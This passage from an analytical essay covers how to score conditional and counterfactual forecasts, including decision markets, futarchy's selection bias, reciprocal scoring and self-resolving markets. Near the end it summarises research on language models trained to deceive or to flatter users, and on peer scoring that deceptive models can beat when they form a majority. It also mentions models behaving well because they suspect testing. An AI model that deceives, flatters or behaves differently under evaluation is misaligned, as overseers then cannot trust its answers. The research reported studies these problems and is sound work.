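Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, got much closer by comparing people who were equally likely to have received training. The trial showed an effect of $1,794 for the subset of men they studied, and their main estimates were between $1,473 and $1,774. Smith and Todd later found that this success depended heavily on which men and which background variables the analysis included. In practice, analysts would have no trial result to show which choices were good.

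In *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008) randomly divided 445 students between two studies. In one, the researchers randomly assigned students to mathematics or vocabulary training, and in the other, students chose which training to take. Adjusting for a wide range of background measurements, including some chosen because they might predict the students' preferences, removed 84–94% of the bias from self-selection. Adjusting only for sex, age, marital status and ethnicity worked poorly.

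More data does not guarantee accurate estimates. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Close Enough?*, compared non-experimental estimates with the results of 663 advertising experiments at Facebook, using more than 5,000 facts about each user. For outcomes such as purchases, the typical advertisement raised the rate by 5%, but the better of their two methods estimated 24%. The students' preferences were fairly easy to measure, but Facebook's system for deciding who sees an advertisement was much harder to reconstruct.

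These studies check methods of analysis, but researchers could test forecasters in the same way by asking them to predict the results of unpublished trials. That would score interventional forecasts about the real world, at least for treatments that somebody was willing to assign at random.

### From repeatable worlds to real history

People who can rerun a world don't need a forecast of what would happen in it. Karvonen and colleagues make this point about their own test, since anyone with access to the model could edit the prompt and see what happens. They defend the test as a stand-in for questions that have the same form but no checkable answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. A tool that fails on questions with known answers deserves little trust on the others. Success justifies more trust, but how much depends on how similar the two kinds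 of question are.

Some skill probably carries over between real and simulated worlds. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on real events and then won in simulated worlds that most of them had not studied. This suggests that some of the same habits help in both, such as starting from how often an outcome usually occurs. In *Philip Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, Tetlock lists three ways in which Civilization V resembles the real world: many causes interact, some steps cannot be undone, and chance plays a part.

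But FOCUS tested people with proven real-world skill on simulations, whereas its sponsors wanted methods that worked in simulations and would also work for real intelligence analysis. Tetlock called this "the really big question". In 2017 he had told 80,000 Hours, in *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, that training in calibration transfers only modestly between subjects, and he advised people to practise on judgments close to the ones they care about. The psychologist Don Moore told Quartz he had similar doubts, because his research suggests that people who overcome overconfidence in one area may keep it in others.

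The designer of a simulated world has also already decided which causes matter, which is often the hardest part of working out a historical counterfactual. In Freeciv, the effects of becoming a republic are written into the rules, so a forecaster who knows the rules can predict many of them. A forecaster has no such rules to consult when a real country changes its constitution, and its people may respond in ways that nobody had considered.

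One response is to build simulations closer to reality. *The simulation manifesto* (Lustick and Tetlock, 2021) argues for programs that replay history from its starting conditions, using chance and the best available theories from social science. Such programs could help analysts explore possibilities, but using them to score analysts' forecasts is risky. If the theory is wrong, a forecaster who is right about the world loses points for disagreeing with the theory. For example, Pulse, the simulated patient described earlier, got some measurements wrong, and a doctor who predicted those measurements correctly would have failed a test based on Pulse.

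A safer use of simulations is to test methods of reasoning instead of conclusions about the world. *DARPA Ground Truth* describes a programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA did this. Research teams collected data from simulated social systems and used social science methods to look for causes, make predictions and recommend actions. The organisers could look up the true causes in the simulation's code, so they could tell when a method had found the wrong ones. A method that cannot find the causes in a simple artificial society is unlikely to find them in a real one.

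For actual history, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock settled for what they called a "silver" standard in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (2021). They estimated how much a different past would change experts' views of the present and future. For instance, they estimated that if Taiwan had prepared more for its own defence, the experts most worried about China would have put the probability of Chinese military aggression within ten years at 32% instead of 39%. This measures how important the experts think an event was, but they could all be mistaken.

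Researchers could check whether simulated tests identify good counterfactual forecasters. They could rank forecasters by their scores on simulated interventions, then see how well the ranking predicts accuracy on real trials and on conditional questions whose conditions occurred. As with coherence, they would have to control for general forecasting ability. If the simulated scores still helped predict accuracy, they would give some reason to trust one forecaster over another on a question that will never resolve.

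## Real conditional forecasts and conditional markets

Forecasting platforms and betting markets ask conditional questions about real elections, policies and companies. Some of the conditions are met, and the forecasts that depend on them are scored, so a forecaster or market builds up a record over time. But when a question pairs a forecast of what happens if a condition is met with one of what happens if it isn't, only one of the two can ever be scored, and which one is rarely determined at random.

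### Pairs of questions and pairs of prices

Metaculus calls the condition in a conditional pair the "parent" question and the outcome the "child" question, and notes that two forecasters can agree on both yet disagree widely about how they are related. In the earlier pair about Bing's market share and Alphabet's value, suppose Ana and Ben both give Bing a 20% chance and Alphabet's fall a 46.4% chance. Ana puts the fall at 56% if Bing succeeds and 44% if it doesn't, while Ben says 40% and 48%. If Bing falls short, as both expect, Metaculus compares Ana's 44% with Ben's 48% and annuls the forecasts on which they differ by 16 points. When two people agree about the parent and the child, any disagreement about how they are related must be larger in the unlikely arm than in the likely one, here by a factor of 80/20, or four.

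Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a 14-month tournament, posed one new pair of conditional questions a week, about 60 pairs in all. Forecasters answered both questions in each pair, but only one condition could occur, so at most half of their answers could be scored.

Markets can produce the same pair of numbers. The economist Robin Hanson's *Conditional Markets* describes a design in which $1 buys four tickets, one for each combination of whether the United States moves troops and whether war follows. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so the seller takes no risk. If "troops and war" trades at 12 cents and "troops and no war" at 28 cents, the market's probability of war given a troop movement is 12/(12 + 28), or 30%. If "no troops and war" trades at 6 cents and "no troops and no war" at 54 cents, the probability of war without a troop movement is 6/(6 + 54), or 10%.

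Hanson calls this a *decision market* when it is meant to advise on a choice. He first posted the idea in April 1996, according to his *My Best Idea* (2026). He uses the name *futarchy* for a form of government in which markets estimate which policies would most improve an agreed measure of welfare.

### Forecasts of two presidencies

In 2020 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Hypermind for forecasts of five American indicators, each conditional on Donald Trump winning or not winning that year's election. Forecasters answered between August and November. Trump lost, so only the forecasts conditional on him not winning could be scored. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*, written by an Open Philanthropy employee, reports how those forecasts did on the questions about 2022.

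| Indicator | Score (0 = even spread) | Probability placed at or below the true value | Gap between the two arms, as a share of the allowed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 share index | 2.88 | 42% | 7.5% |
| GDP | 1.44 | 93% | 0.3% |
| World Happiness Report rank | −1.05 | 5% | 1.6% |
| Employment among people of prime working age | −2.38 | 99.5% | 0.8% |
| COVID-19 deaths | minus infinity | 100% | 8.8% |

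The score compares the probability forecasters gave the true value with the probability it would have had if spread evenly over the allowed range. Each extra point means they gave the true value twice as much probability. They gave the true value of the S&P 500 about seven times as much as an even spread would have, and the true employment figure about a fifth as much. They gave no probability to the true number of COVID-19 deaths, having expected between 100,000 and 300,000 when the actual figure, according to the post, was 750,000.

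Two out of five forecasts beat an even spread. The post's after-the-fact guess is that the S&P 500 and GDP were easier to forecast because forecasters could extrapolate or borrow from financial markets.

The gaps between the arms were mostly small. On average, forecasters expected the United States to rank 19.9th for happiness under Trump and 18.4th otherwise. It ranked 15th, so the error in the scored arm was more than twice the gap. For COVID-19 deaths, the error was about 13 times the gap. The post concludes that when a method's errors are larger than the difference it predicts, we should be less inclined to treat that difference as signal.

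That is a sensible rule of thumb, but errors common to both arms cancel when we subtract one from the other. The forecasters missed the waves of infection caused by new variants, which would probably have arrived under either president. If each arm is typically off by 100,000 deaths and the errors are unrelated, the predicted gap is typically off by about 141,000. If the errors correlate at 0.98, the gap is typically off by only 20,000. The Hypermind forecasts could therefore have been roughly right about the difference a president makes even if they were badly wrong about deaths. We can't measure that correlation from past forecasts, because we can never score both arms of a pair.

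The usual confounding also applies, because Trump's chances in November depended partly on how the pandemic was going. A forecaster who thought he would win only if infections fell sharply in the autumn should have predicted fewer deaths given a Trump victory, whatever she thought of his policies.

These may have been poor questions for the purpose. The post questions whether presidents have much effect on economic growth, and notes that other pairs produce wider gaps. Metaculus forecasts, for example, put the chance that the United States restricts computing capacity before 2050 at 37% if human-level AI arrives by 2040 and 22% if it does not. A wider gap is more interesting, but we have no more reason to think it correct.

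### Letting the prices decide

If conditional markets put the chance of war at 30% with a troop movement and 10% without one, the difference may arise only because presidents move troops when war is already likely. The forecasts for Clinton and Bush had the same flaw, because both depended on what happened to the North Korean leader.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* considers two repairs. One is to open separate markets for each possible fate of the North Korean leader. He keeps power in four of the seven possible states of the world, and in those the chance of an attack is one half whoever wins the election. In the other three there is no attack. Weighting the two cases gives 4/7 × 1/2 = 2/7 for both candidates, which is the right answer. But traders have to agree on the common causes, and the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of causes. Ten yes-or-no causes make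 1,024 combinations for each candidate, and the exchange would refund nearly every bet.

The other fix is to promise in advance to choose the president by market prices alone. A foreign leader's fate could then affect the choice only by affecting the prices. According to the article, this would work in theory.

The blogger Dynomight argued in 2025 that it would not, using an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads, so coin A is the better choice by one percentage point. People trade tickets that pay $1 for heads. When trading closes, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds the tickets on the other.

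Now suppose the traders learn before the market closes which kind of coin B is. If it always lands heads, its price rises, the organiser flips it and everyone holding a B ticket wins. If it always lands tails, its price falls, the organiser flips coin A instead and holders of B tickets get their money back. A ticket on B can hardly lose, so a trader should pay far more than 60 cents for it, even though she thinks coin A is more likely to land heads. Prices alone decide which coin is flipped, as promised, but the final prices will contain information she lacks when she bids, so the organiser's choice to flip coin B is still evidence about coin B.

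### The coin market

*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts how Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, turned this into a real market. The market used the rules above, with the nature of coin B to be revealed 24 hours before the close. Traders knew that coin A was more likely to land heads but still bid coin B far above it.

Theory says they should have. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, works through the case, allowing for a small chance that the final prices pick the wrong coin. If that chance is 5%, an early ticket on B is worth about 96 cents, since

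0.59 × 0.95 / (0.59 × 0.95 + 0.41 × 0.05) ≈ 0.96.

Dynomight saw the result as vindication but acknowledged that the prices were right by the time the market closed, which was after the reveal. An organiser who looked only at the closing prices would have made a good choice.

Dynomight then proposed a version in which the closing prices would be wrong too. Each day the organiser draws a random number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market, a 2 reveals the nature of coin B, and any other number changes nothing. The close and the reveal are equally likely to come first. In 200 repetitions, the market closes first about 100 times. The organiser flips coin B in each of these, and it lands heads 59 times. In the other 100, the reveal comes first, and the organiser flips coin B only in the 59 cases where it is revealed to always land heads. That makes 118 heads in 159 flips, so before the reveal a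 ticket on B is worth 74 cents. If the market closes first, that price leads the organiser to flip B, even though it is the worse coin.

With these coins, the mistake lowers the chance of heads by one percentage point, but the loss can be much larger. If coin B had only a 45% chance of being the always-heads kind, the same calculation would give 90 heads in 145 flips, or a price of 62 cents, and the market would still choose coin B over a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

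Hanson agrees that the prices are badly biased in both versions and that following them naively would be a mistake. The dispute is over how often real decisions resemble these cases. The experiment can't settle that, because its rules guaranteed that decisive news would arrive between the bidding and the choice. It does show ordinary traders noticing the incentive and acting on it.

### Hanson's defence

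Hanson calls this bias decision selection bias and says he has discussed it since 1999. It arises only when traders set a price, then news comes out, and then somebody decides. His remedies all break that order.

Hanson's central claim is that conditional and causal estimates differ in a decision market only when the decision depends on information that the prices don't reflect. People who know what the decision-maker knows should therefore be free to trade, or the decision-maker should publish what she knows. She should also announce the decision just before making it, so that traders need not worry about later news. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson adds that the organisers should read the prices over a short, known window and pay more for information just before it opens, to encourage traders to reveal anything they are holding back.

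If nobody knows when the decision will come, as in Dynomight's second version, Hanson would add an option to wait. At each possible moment, the market compares flipping coin A now, flipping coin B now, and deciding later. Tickets on "coin B now" are refunded if the choice is to wait, so future news can't raise their value and they should trade at 59 cents. The extra option also improves the decision. If the organiser can wait for the reveal at no cost, she has a 59% chance of learning that coin B will land heads and can otherwise flip coin A, so her overall chance of heads is about 84%.

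Hanson also thinks the bias seldom reverses the advice. A simplified version of his example, in which a company is deciding whether to dump its chief executive, shows how the bias works. The company is worth $100 million without her and either $40 million or $150 million with her, with equal probability, and only the board knows which. For anyone without the board's knowledge, dumping her is slightly better, at $100 million against an average of $95 million. But traders know that the board will keep her only if she is worth keeping, so they price the company at $150 million if she stays and $100 million if she goes, which makes keeping her look better.

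Hanson built his example as a worst case, and he reports that the problem was rare among the other patterns of company value he tried. How rare it is among real decisions depends on what boards and governments know that traders don't, and we can't learn that from invented patterns. The problem disappears from his example if the directors may trade, because when the true value is $40 million, they sell until the price falls to that amount.

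Hanson's last remedy is random choice. A government could commit to rolling two dice and, if both came up 1, tossing a coin to decide the policy. Prices conditional on a double 1 would then estimate causal effects. Adopting bad policies at random is harmful, so he prefers to randomly reject about 5% of the changes the market would otherwise have approved. That should give good estimates of what happens without a change, but the estimates for adopted changes could still be biased.

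### Can a market create its own confounding?

Dynomight's coin example relies on a secret from outside the market. A critic of futarchy argued in 2026 that traders' beliefs about one another are enough to cause the same problem. The critic's example is a proposal to build an enormous bronze bull in New York as a monument to prosperity. The bull would do slightly more harm than good. If traders think that a market approves such extravagance only when the economy is strong, they should treat approval as a sign of a strong economy and price it accordingly.

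Suppose welfare is 100 in good times and 80 in bad times, each equally likely, and the statue subtracts 2. Traders believe the market would approve the statue in 70% of good times and 30% of bad ones. Expected welfare is then 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 − 2 = 92 given approval and 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80 = 86 given rejection, so the market approves the statue even though it lowers welfare. According to the critic, a trader who bet on the statue's actual effect would lose money, and the traders' belief is self-fulfilling because those with good news about the economy buy approval tickets. The same logic would lead a market to reject a useful bailout, because approving it would suggest a crisis.

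Making 5% of decisions by coin toss hardly helps if tickets pay out on every decision. The 70% and 30% become 69% and 31%, and the statue's apparent advantage falls from 6 to 5.6. More than three-quarters of decisions would have to be made by coin toss before market prices favored rejecting the statue.

The exchange could instead pay out only when the coin decides and refund every other bet. Approval would then trade at 88 and rejection at 90, which are the correct prices. The critic replies that this makes manipulation cheap. A contractor who wants a government contract can bid up the market's forecast of how well it would do, and if bets settle one time in a hundred, it risks its money only that often. An honest trader who bets against the contractor collects just as rarely. But the exchange can multiply the stakes to match, or let traders bet the same dollar in a hundred markets and settle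 only one, chosen by lottery. Either change restores the honest trader's reward.

The critic's calculation has a weakness, because it assumes a link between good times and approval without deriving it from how people trade. When prices alone decide, traders near the close can see which way the decision is going. Once approval is almost certain, it gives no information about the economy, so the approval price should settle at 88. The rejection price is more of a worry. The exchange is going to refund those tickets, so their price can stay at 86 without costing anyone money. These prices would then lead to the statue being built, and the forecast of 88 would score well.

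A trader who knows that rejection is worth 90 could buy rejection tickets until their price passed 88. That would block the statue and make her a profit on average, unless other traders took her buying as a sign that she had bad news about the economy and sold to her. Hanson's random rejections would help here. If a lottery overturns one approval in twenty, then when the market is about to approve the statue, any rejection would most likely come from the lottery, so rejection tickets should trade near 90.

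A commenter on Hanson's article objected that the market would have to be conditional on the decision being made at random. The commenter has a point while the outcome is still open. If the market would approve half of all proposals anyway, random rejections make up only about 5% of all rejections, too few to move the price much. Hanson writes that theory is of limited use here and hopes to run laboratory experiments.

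### Markets that have made choices

The most careful real decision market so far chose which scientific experiments to repeat. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024), 162 social scientists traded on whether 41 published findings would replicate. The researchers promised to repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 chosen at random from the remaining 17. They scaled up the payoffs on the random picks to compensate for their small chance of selection, as Chen and colleagues' lottery requires.

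The market predicted that 87% of the top group and 30% of the bottom group would replicate. The actual rates were 83% and 33%. Across all 26 studies, the market's Brier score was 0.188 (lower is better), and a simple survey of the same people did almost as well, at 0.202.

Fifteen studies were never repeated, and the score probably overstates how accurate the market's forecasts were for those. The researchers deliberately repeated the studies with the highest and lowest prices, which are easier to forecast. A perfectly calibrated market would have an expected Brier score of 0.11 on a study priced at 87% and 0.24 on one priced at 58%. The only fair sample of the middle group is the two studies picked at random. Neither replicated, but two studies are too few to support much of a conclusion. Confounding was not a problem for this market, because repeating an experiment does not change whether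 its finding is true.

A smaller experiment by the blockchain organisation Kleros is an example of selection. *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026) reports that 113 people traded with real money on how Kleros' chief technology officer would rate 16 films if he watched them, and that he watched five.

| Film | Why he watched it | Market's forecast (percentile) | His rating (percentile) |
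|---|---|---|---|
| *12 Angry Men* | Among the top three prices | 71 | 27 |
| *Alien* | Among the top three prices | 70 | 23 |
| *Bacurau* | Among the top three prices | 67 | 30 |
| *Judge Dredd* | Random choice | 54 | 37 |
| *Demolition Man* | His own choice | 61 | 76 |

The market overrated its own favourites by 43 points on average and the random film by 17, and underrated the film the judge chose himself by 15. The films with the highest prices tend to be ones that traders have overrated, whereas the judge chooses using knowledge of his own taste that the traders lack. Five films are too few to prove much, and the error on the random film suggests that prices were too high in general. Kleros thinks one reason is that the judge tends to rate films he liked, so an average film lands low on his scale. Still, a verdict on this market based on its realised forecasts would depend on how the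 films were chosen.

The blockchain network Optimism used a play-money market to award grants. Its *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* (2025) describes how 430 forecasters predicted how much each of 22 projects would add to the assets deposited on the network if it received a grant. The five projects with the highest forecasts received grants. Forecasters expected these five to add about $239 million in total, but the projects added about $31 million. Rocket Pool, which had the highest forecast at $59 million, added nothing. The market's picks still outgrew those of Optimism's expert council by about $32.5 million, almost entirely because of one project that the market picked and the council ranked sixth, one point short of its top five.

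The forecasters estimated only what would happen with a grant, so the market could favor projects that would have grown just as much without one. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared projects on either side of the cut-off, where the fifth and sixth had almost identical forecasts but only the fifth received money. The grants appeared to help, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after the analysis adjusted for each project's earlier growth. With five funded projects and 17 others, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect, but the result is what we would expect if the market had mainly selected projects that were already doing well.

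### From scored arms to void ones

A good record on conditions that occurred can be a poor guide to accuracy on void questions, whose conditions did not occur, because the conditions that occur are usually the likely ones rather than a random sample. For example, a forecaster might answer 200 conditional questions, half with conditions that have a 90% chance and half with conditions that have a 10% chance. Her average Brier score would be 0.10 on the first half and 0.30 on the second, where she has less experience. About 90 of the likely conditions and 10 of the unlikely ones occur, so her published score is 0.12. Her void answers, on the other 10 likely conditions and 90 unlikely ones, would have averaged 0.28.

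An analyst who knows how likely each condition was can correct for this by reweighting, as researchers do with medical records. To estimate the error on the void answers, she weights each scored forecast by (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of its condition. A forecast with a 10% condition gets a weight of 9, and one with a 90% condition gets a weight of 1/9, which gives the correct figure of 0.28. Platforms that ask for conditional forecasts could make this possible by also recording a forecast of the condition, as Metaculus does with its parent questions.

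As with the medical records, the correction fails when the decision-maker, such as the film-watcher or the board of directors, knows something the forecasters don't. The estimate is also unreliable when only ten scored forecasts are used to represent 90 void ones.

Even if the correction works, it validates only P(Y|X), not P(Y|do(X)). Close decisions offer the best chance to separate a decision's causal effect from what the decision reveals about the world. An election decided by a few hundred votes is close to a coin toss, so the result reveals little else about the country. For this reason, Hanson has suggested markets conditional on a close result. If Open Philanthropy had asked for forecasts conditional on Trump narrowly winning and narrowly losing, the difference between them would have come closer to measuring the effect of his presidency, but neither forecast could have been scored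 if the result had not been close.

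## Scoring answers by other judges' answers

An organiser can score a forecaster's answer to a conditional question against other people's answers, which exist whether or not the condition occurs. Karger and colleagues propose *reciprocal scoring*, in which forecasters with strong records work in two groups that cannot communicate with each other. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other group and earns more the closer she gets. If she expects the other group to be careful and well informed, her best guess at its median is also her best guess at the truth.

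Because payment does not depend on an outcome, the organiser can ask for an interventional forecast directly. Karger and colleagues asked how many Americans would die of COVID-19 if the government imposed a policy immediately and nothing else changed, and compared the answers with a baseline forecast. This wording avoids the confounding that affects ordinary conditional forecasts about such a policy.

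### Which answer to agree on

Rewarding agreement creates more than one stable outcome. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. If two of them say 0, the third would lose the prize by saying anything else, so everyone saying 0 is an equilibrium. For the same reason, so is everyone saying 100 million or everyone saying 500 million.

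Now suppose Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster always does careful research, whatever the prize. They can't win without matching her answer, so if the prize is worth the effort and they expect careful research to lead everyone to the same number, they will do the research too, and the 500 million equilibrium is the only one left.

This argument depends on a prize that requires everyone to match. In practice the method pays forecasters by how close they are to the other group's median, which one diligent person cannot move. If ten people in a group of eleven say 0 and Anna says 500 million, the median is still 0, so the lazy equilibrium remains. Most of the group must therefore be diligent, which is why the method relies on forecasters with proven records. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that they must also know that the others are good, and know that the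 others know it.

A forecaster also has a reason to ignore evidence that she thinks the other group lacks, such as an article in a language few people read. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups that share information freely. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. In a group of 11, it is 31%.

### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

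In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the oil price, COVID-19 cases in New York and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a third by lottery. The table shows the median participant's error, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average. More negative numbers are better.

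| Group | People | Error of best guess | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, no scoring | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For best guesses, reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring against outcomes. The other measure adds up the squared distances between the outcome and each of a forecaster's five percentiles. On that measure, reciprocal scoring produced about two-thirds of the improvement, and the shortfall was statistically significant. The measure may be partly responsible, because forecasters can score better on it by bunching their percentiles together. The group scored against outcomes typically gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions and equally wide ones on the other two.

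The experiment is less informative about void questions than it looks, because participants were predicting the answers of superforecasters who could win prizes for being right about real outcomes. A panel can't win prizes that way on a void question, so it lacks that incentive to be accurate.

The second study, in August 2020, had no outcomes to score the forecasts against. Two teams totaling 22 experienced forecasters predicted American deaths in 2020 under 11 separate policies and two packages. The teams' rankings of the 13 options had a correlation of 0.83. Forecasters expected a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, over 40,000. Forecasts for contact tracing, closing schools and closing indoor dining, all in the middle of the ranking, were within 600 deaths of one another. The baseline forecast was 280,000 deaths and the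 actual number was about 379,000, so the error was more than twice the largest predicted effect.

Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research. The forecasters had put a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people near the bottom, and a study of 114 European regions found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. But the forecasters had ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues reply that their hypothetical order was stricter than most real American ones. Astral Codex Ten suggests that researchers measured what an order adds to the effect of specific closures, whereas the forecasters estimated its total effect.

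Astral Codex Ten finds the rest of the ranking reasonable but would not be very impressed even by a perfect match. A forecaster who has to predict other forecasters' estimates will probably look up the best-known paper on the subject and report its results. The same objection applies to the correlation of 0.83, because the two teams could read the same papers even though they never communicated. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said their reports had sometimes differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average.

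### Paying for unexpected answers

Reciprocal scoring rewards a forecaster for repeating what everyone already thinks. In *Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

Suppose researchers ask 100 epidemiologists whether a mandate would have saved lives, and what percentage of the group will say yes. The typical prediction is 20%, but 30% say yes. Each "yes" then scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and each "no" scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

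The scheme works because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the answer is yes will expect more people to say yes than her colleagues expect. Even if she knows she is in the minority, she therefore expects "yes" to be surprisingly common, which gives her a reason to say it.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the scheme to train language models not to flatter users, describes two conditions that remove most of this incentive. The first is that everybody already knows how opinions are split, so no answer can be surprisingly common. The second is that people reach the same answer for different reasons, so the answer reveals less about what each of them knows. The paper treats the second as a real risk for language models, because different chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer.

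### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design a market that uses its own final forecast in place of the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast, the market closes with some small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. If the previous forecast was p, a forecaster reports q and the final forecast is r, she receives

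r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose she raises the forecast from 50% to 70%. If the market closes at 80%, she earns 0.8 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.17. If it closes at 40%, she loses about 0.17. She does best by reporting the final forecast she expects.

The danger is that she can influence that forecast. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market starts at 50%, and everyone knows that a forecaster's private evidence will lead her to believe either 49% or 99%. She sees the evidence and believes 49%. The next forecaster knows almost nothing and will believe whatever the first one reports. If the market closes after the second forecast, the first forecaster earns almost nothing by honestly reporting 49%, but about 0.64 by reporting 99%.

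The remedy is to score her only against a much later forecaster, who has seen so much other evidence that her lie hardly matters. The last few forecasters, who have nobody far enough after them, receive a flat fee. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium. The proof assumes that forecasters start from the same beliefs and that their private evidence is *conditionally independent*, which means that once we know the true answer, learning one person's evidence doesn't help us predict anyone else's. Each person's evidence must also be at least slightly informative, but never conclusive.

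The number of people needed in between depends on how much they know. Suppose each forecaster on a yes-or-no question has a private clue that is right 80% of the time. According to one of the paper's formulas, 21 later clues are enough to keep a forecaster's expectation of the final forecast within one percentage point of her true belief, whatever she reports. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the formula gives 149.

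The market also has a lazy equilibrium in which everyone repeats the opening forecast. In that case q equals p and almost everyone earns zero, so forecasters have less reason to settle on it than in the example with Anna, Bob and Charlie. These results are all theoretical, and Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments with real forecasters.

### Language models as the peers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, test a related method on language models. Suppose models A and B answer the same question. A third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of A's answer before and after reading B's. B's score is

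log P(A's answer | B's answer) − log P(A's answer).

B therefore scores well if its answer helps the expert to predict A's. The expert doesn't have to know whether either answer is right.

The researchers used 37,079 questions with known answers but hid those answers from the expert. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer answers with high scores. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well. Direct judges did worse than guessing when judging deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while the peer method still worked when the gap was over 100-fold. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert cannot work out the answer alone, so it depends heavily on the other models' answers, and a misleading answer harms its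 predictions more.

Their other results are less encouraging for forecasts. Across subjects, models' average scores correlated with their accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics, but at 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A question about an untried policy is more like a humanities question than a mathematics one. The choice of expert also matters. In one comparison, the scores of individual answers correlated with correctness at 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert and at −0.16 with a seven-billion-parameter one.

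The method can also score deceptive models higher when they make up at least half of the participants. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest models scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when there were two or three. With a much smaller expert, honest models mostly still scored higher.

### Grading the reasoning

Judges can also grade the argument for a counterfactual answer. Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin set out six criteria for this in their 1996 book *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*. A historical counterfactual should state clearly what changes and what follows. The principles that connect the two should be stated, and must be compatible with each other and with the change. The counterfactual should alter as few established facts as possible. The connecting principles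 should fit accepted theory and known statistical patterns, and they should have other implications that researchers can check.

An example is the claim that Austria-Hungary would not have attacked Serbia in 1914 if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo. The claim requires only a small change to history, since the assassin nearly missed his chance. It assumes that Austria would not go to war without a grave provocation, which historians can check against the Balkan crises of 1912 and 1913, when Austria considered attacking Serbia but held back. The six criteria can eliminate careless claims, but the rival claim that another crisis would soon have started the war might also satisfy all of them.

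*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar kind of grading. Its benchmark, WhatIfBench (separate from the time-series test WhatIf-Bench mentioned earlier), has 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become popular. A language model, GPT-5.4, breaks each response into claims and the causal links between them. The process score is the percentage of links that the response explicitly supports. For the rubric score, GPT-5.4 grades the response from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as whether it keeps to the premise, explains the main mechanisms and acknowledges uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two.

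GPT-5.5 scored highest of six leading models, with 64.6 out of 100, and the lowest score was 52.0. The most common fault in weak responses was naming a plausible consequence without explaining how it would come about. Models did better on science and engineering than on history and society.

Wang and colleagues validated the grader in several ways:

- Three human audits judged 89–92% of the extracted links valid.
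- The final scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human scores, compared with 0.94 between humans.
- A grader from another company, Claude Sonnet 5, ranked the six models in the same order, and its scores differed by 0.63 points on average.
- Responses that merely restated the question scored 6.

These checks show that the program grades much as people do, but not that highly graded answers are more often right. Wang and colleagues state that the process score measures coherence and textual support, not causal truth, so a response that clearly explains a false mechanism can get full marks for process. The score also depends on presentation. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to use a particular method of causal reasoning, its process score rose from 57 to 68 on history and society but fell from 73 to 64 on science and engineering.

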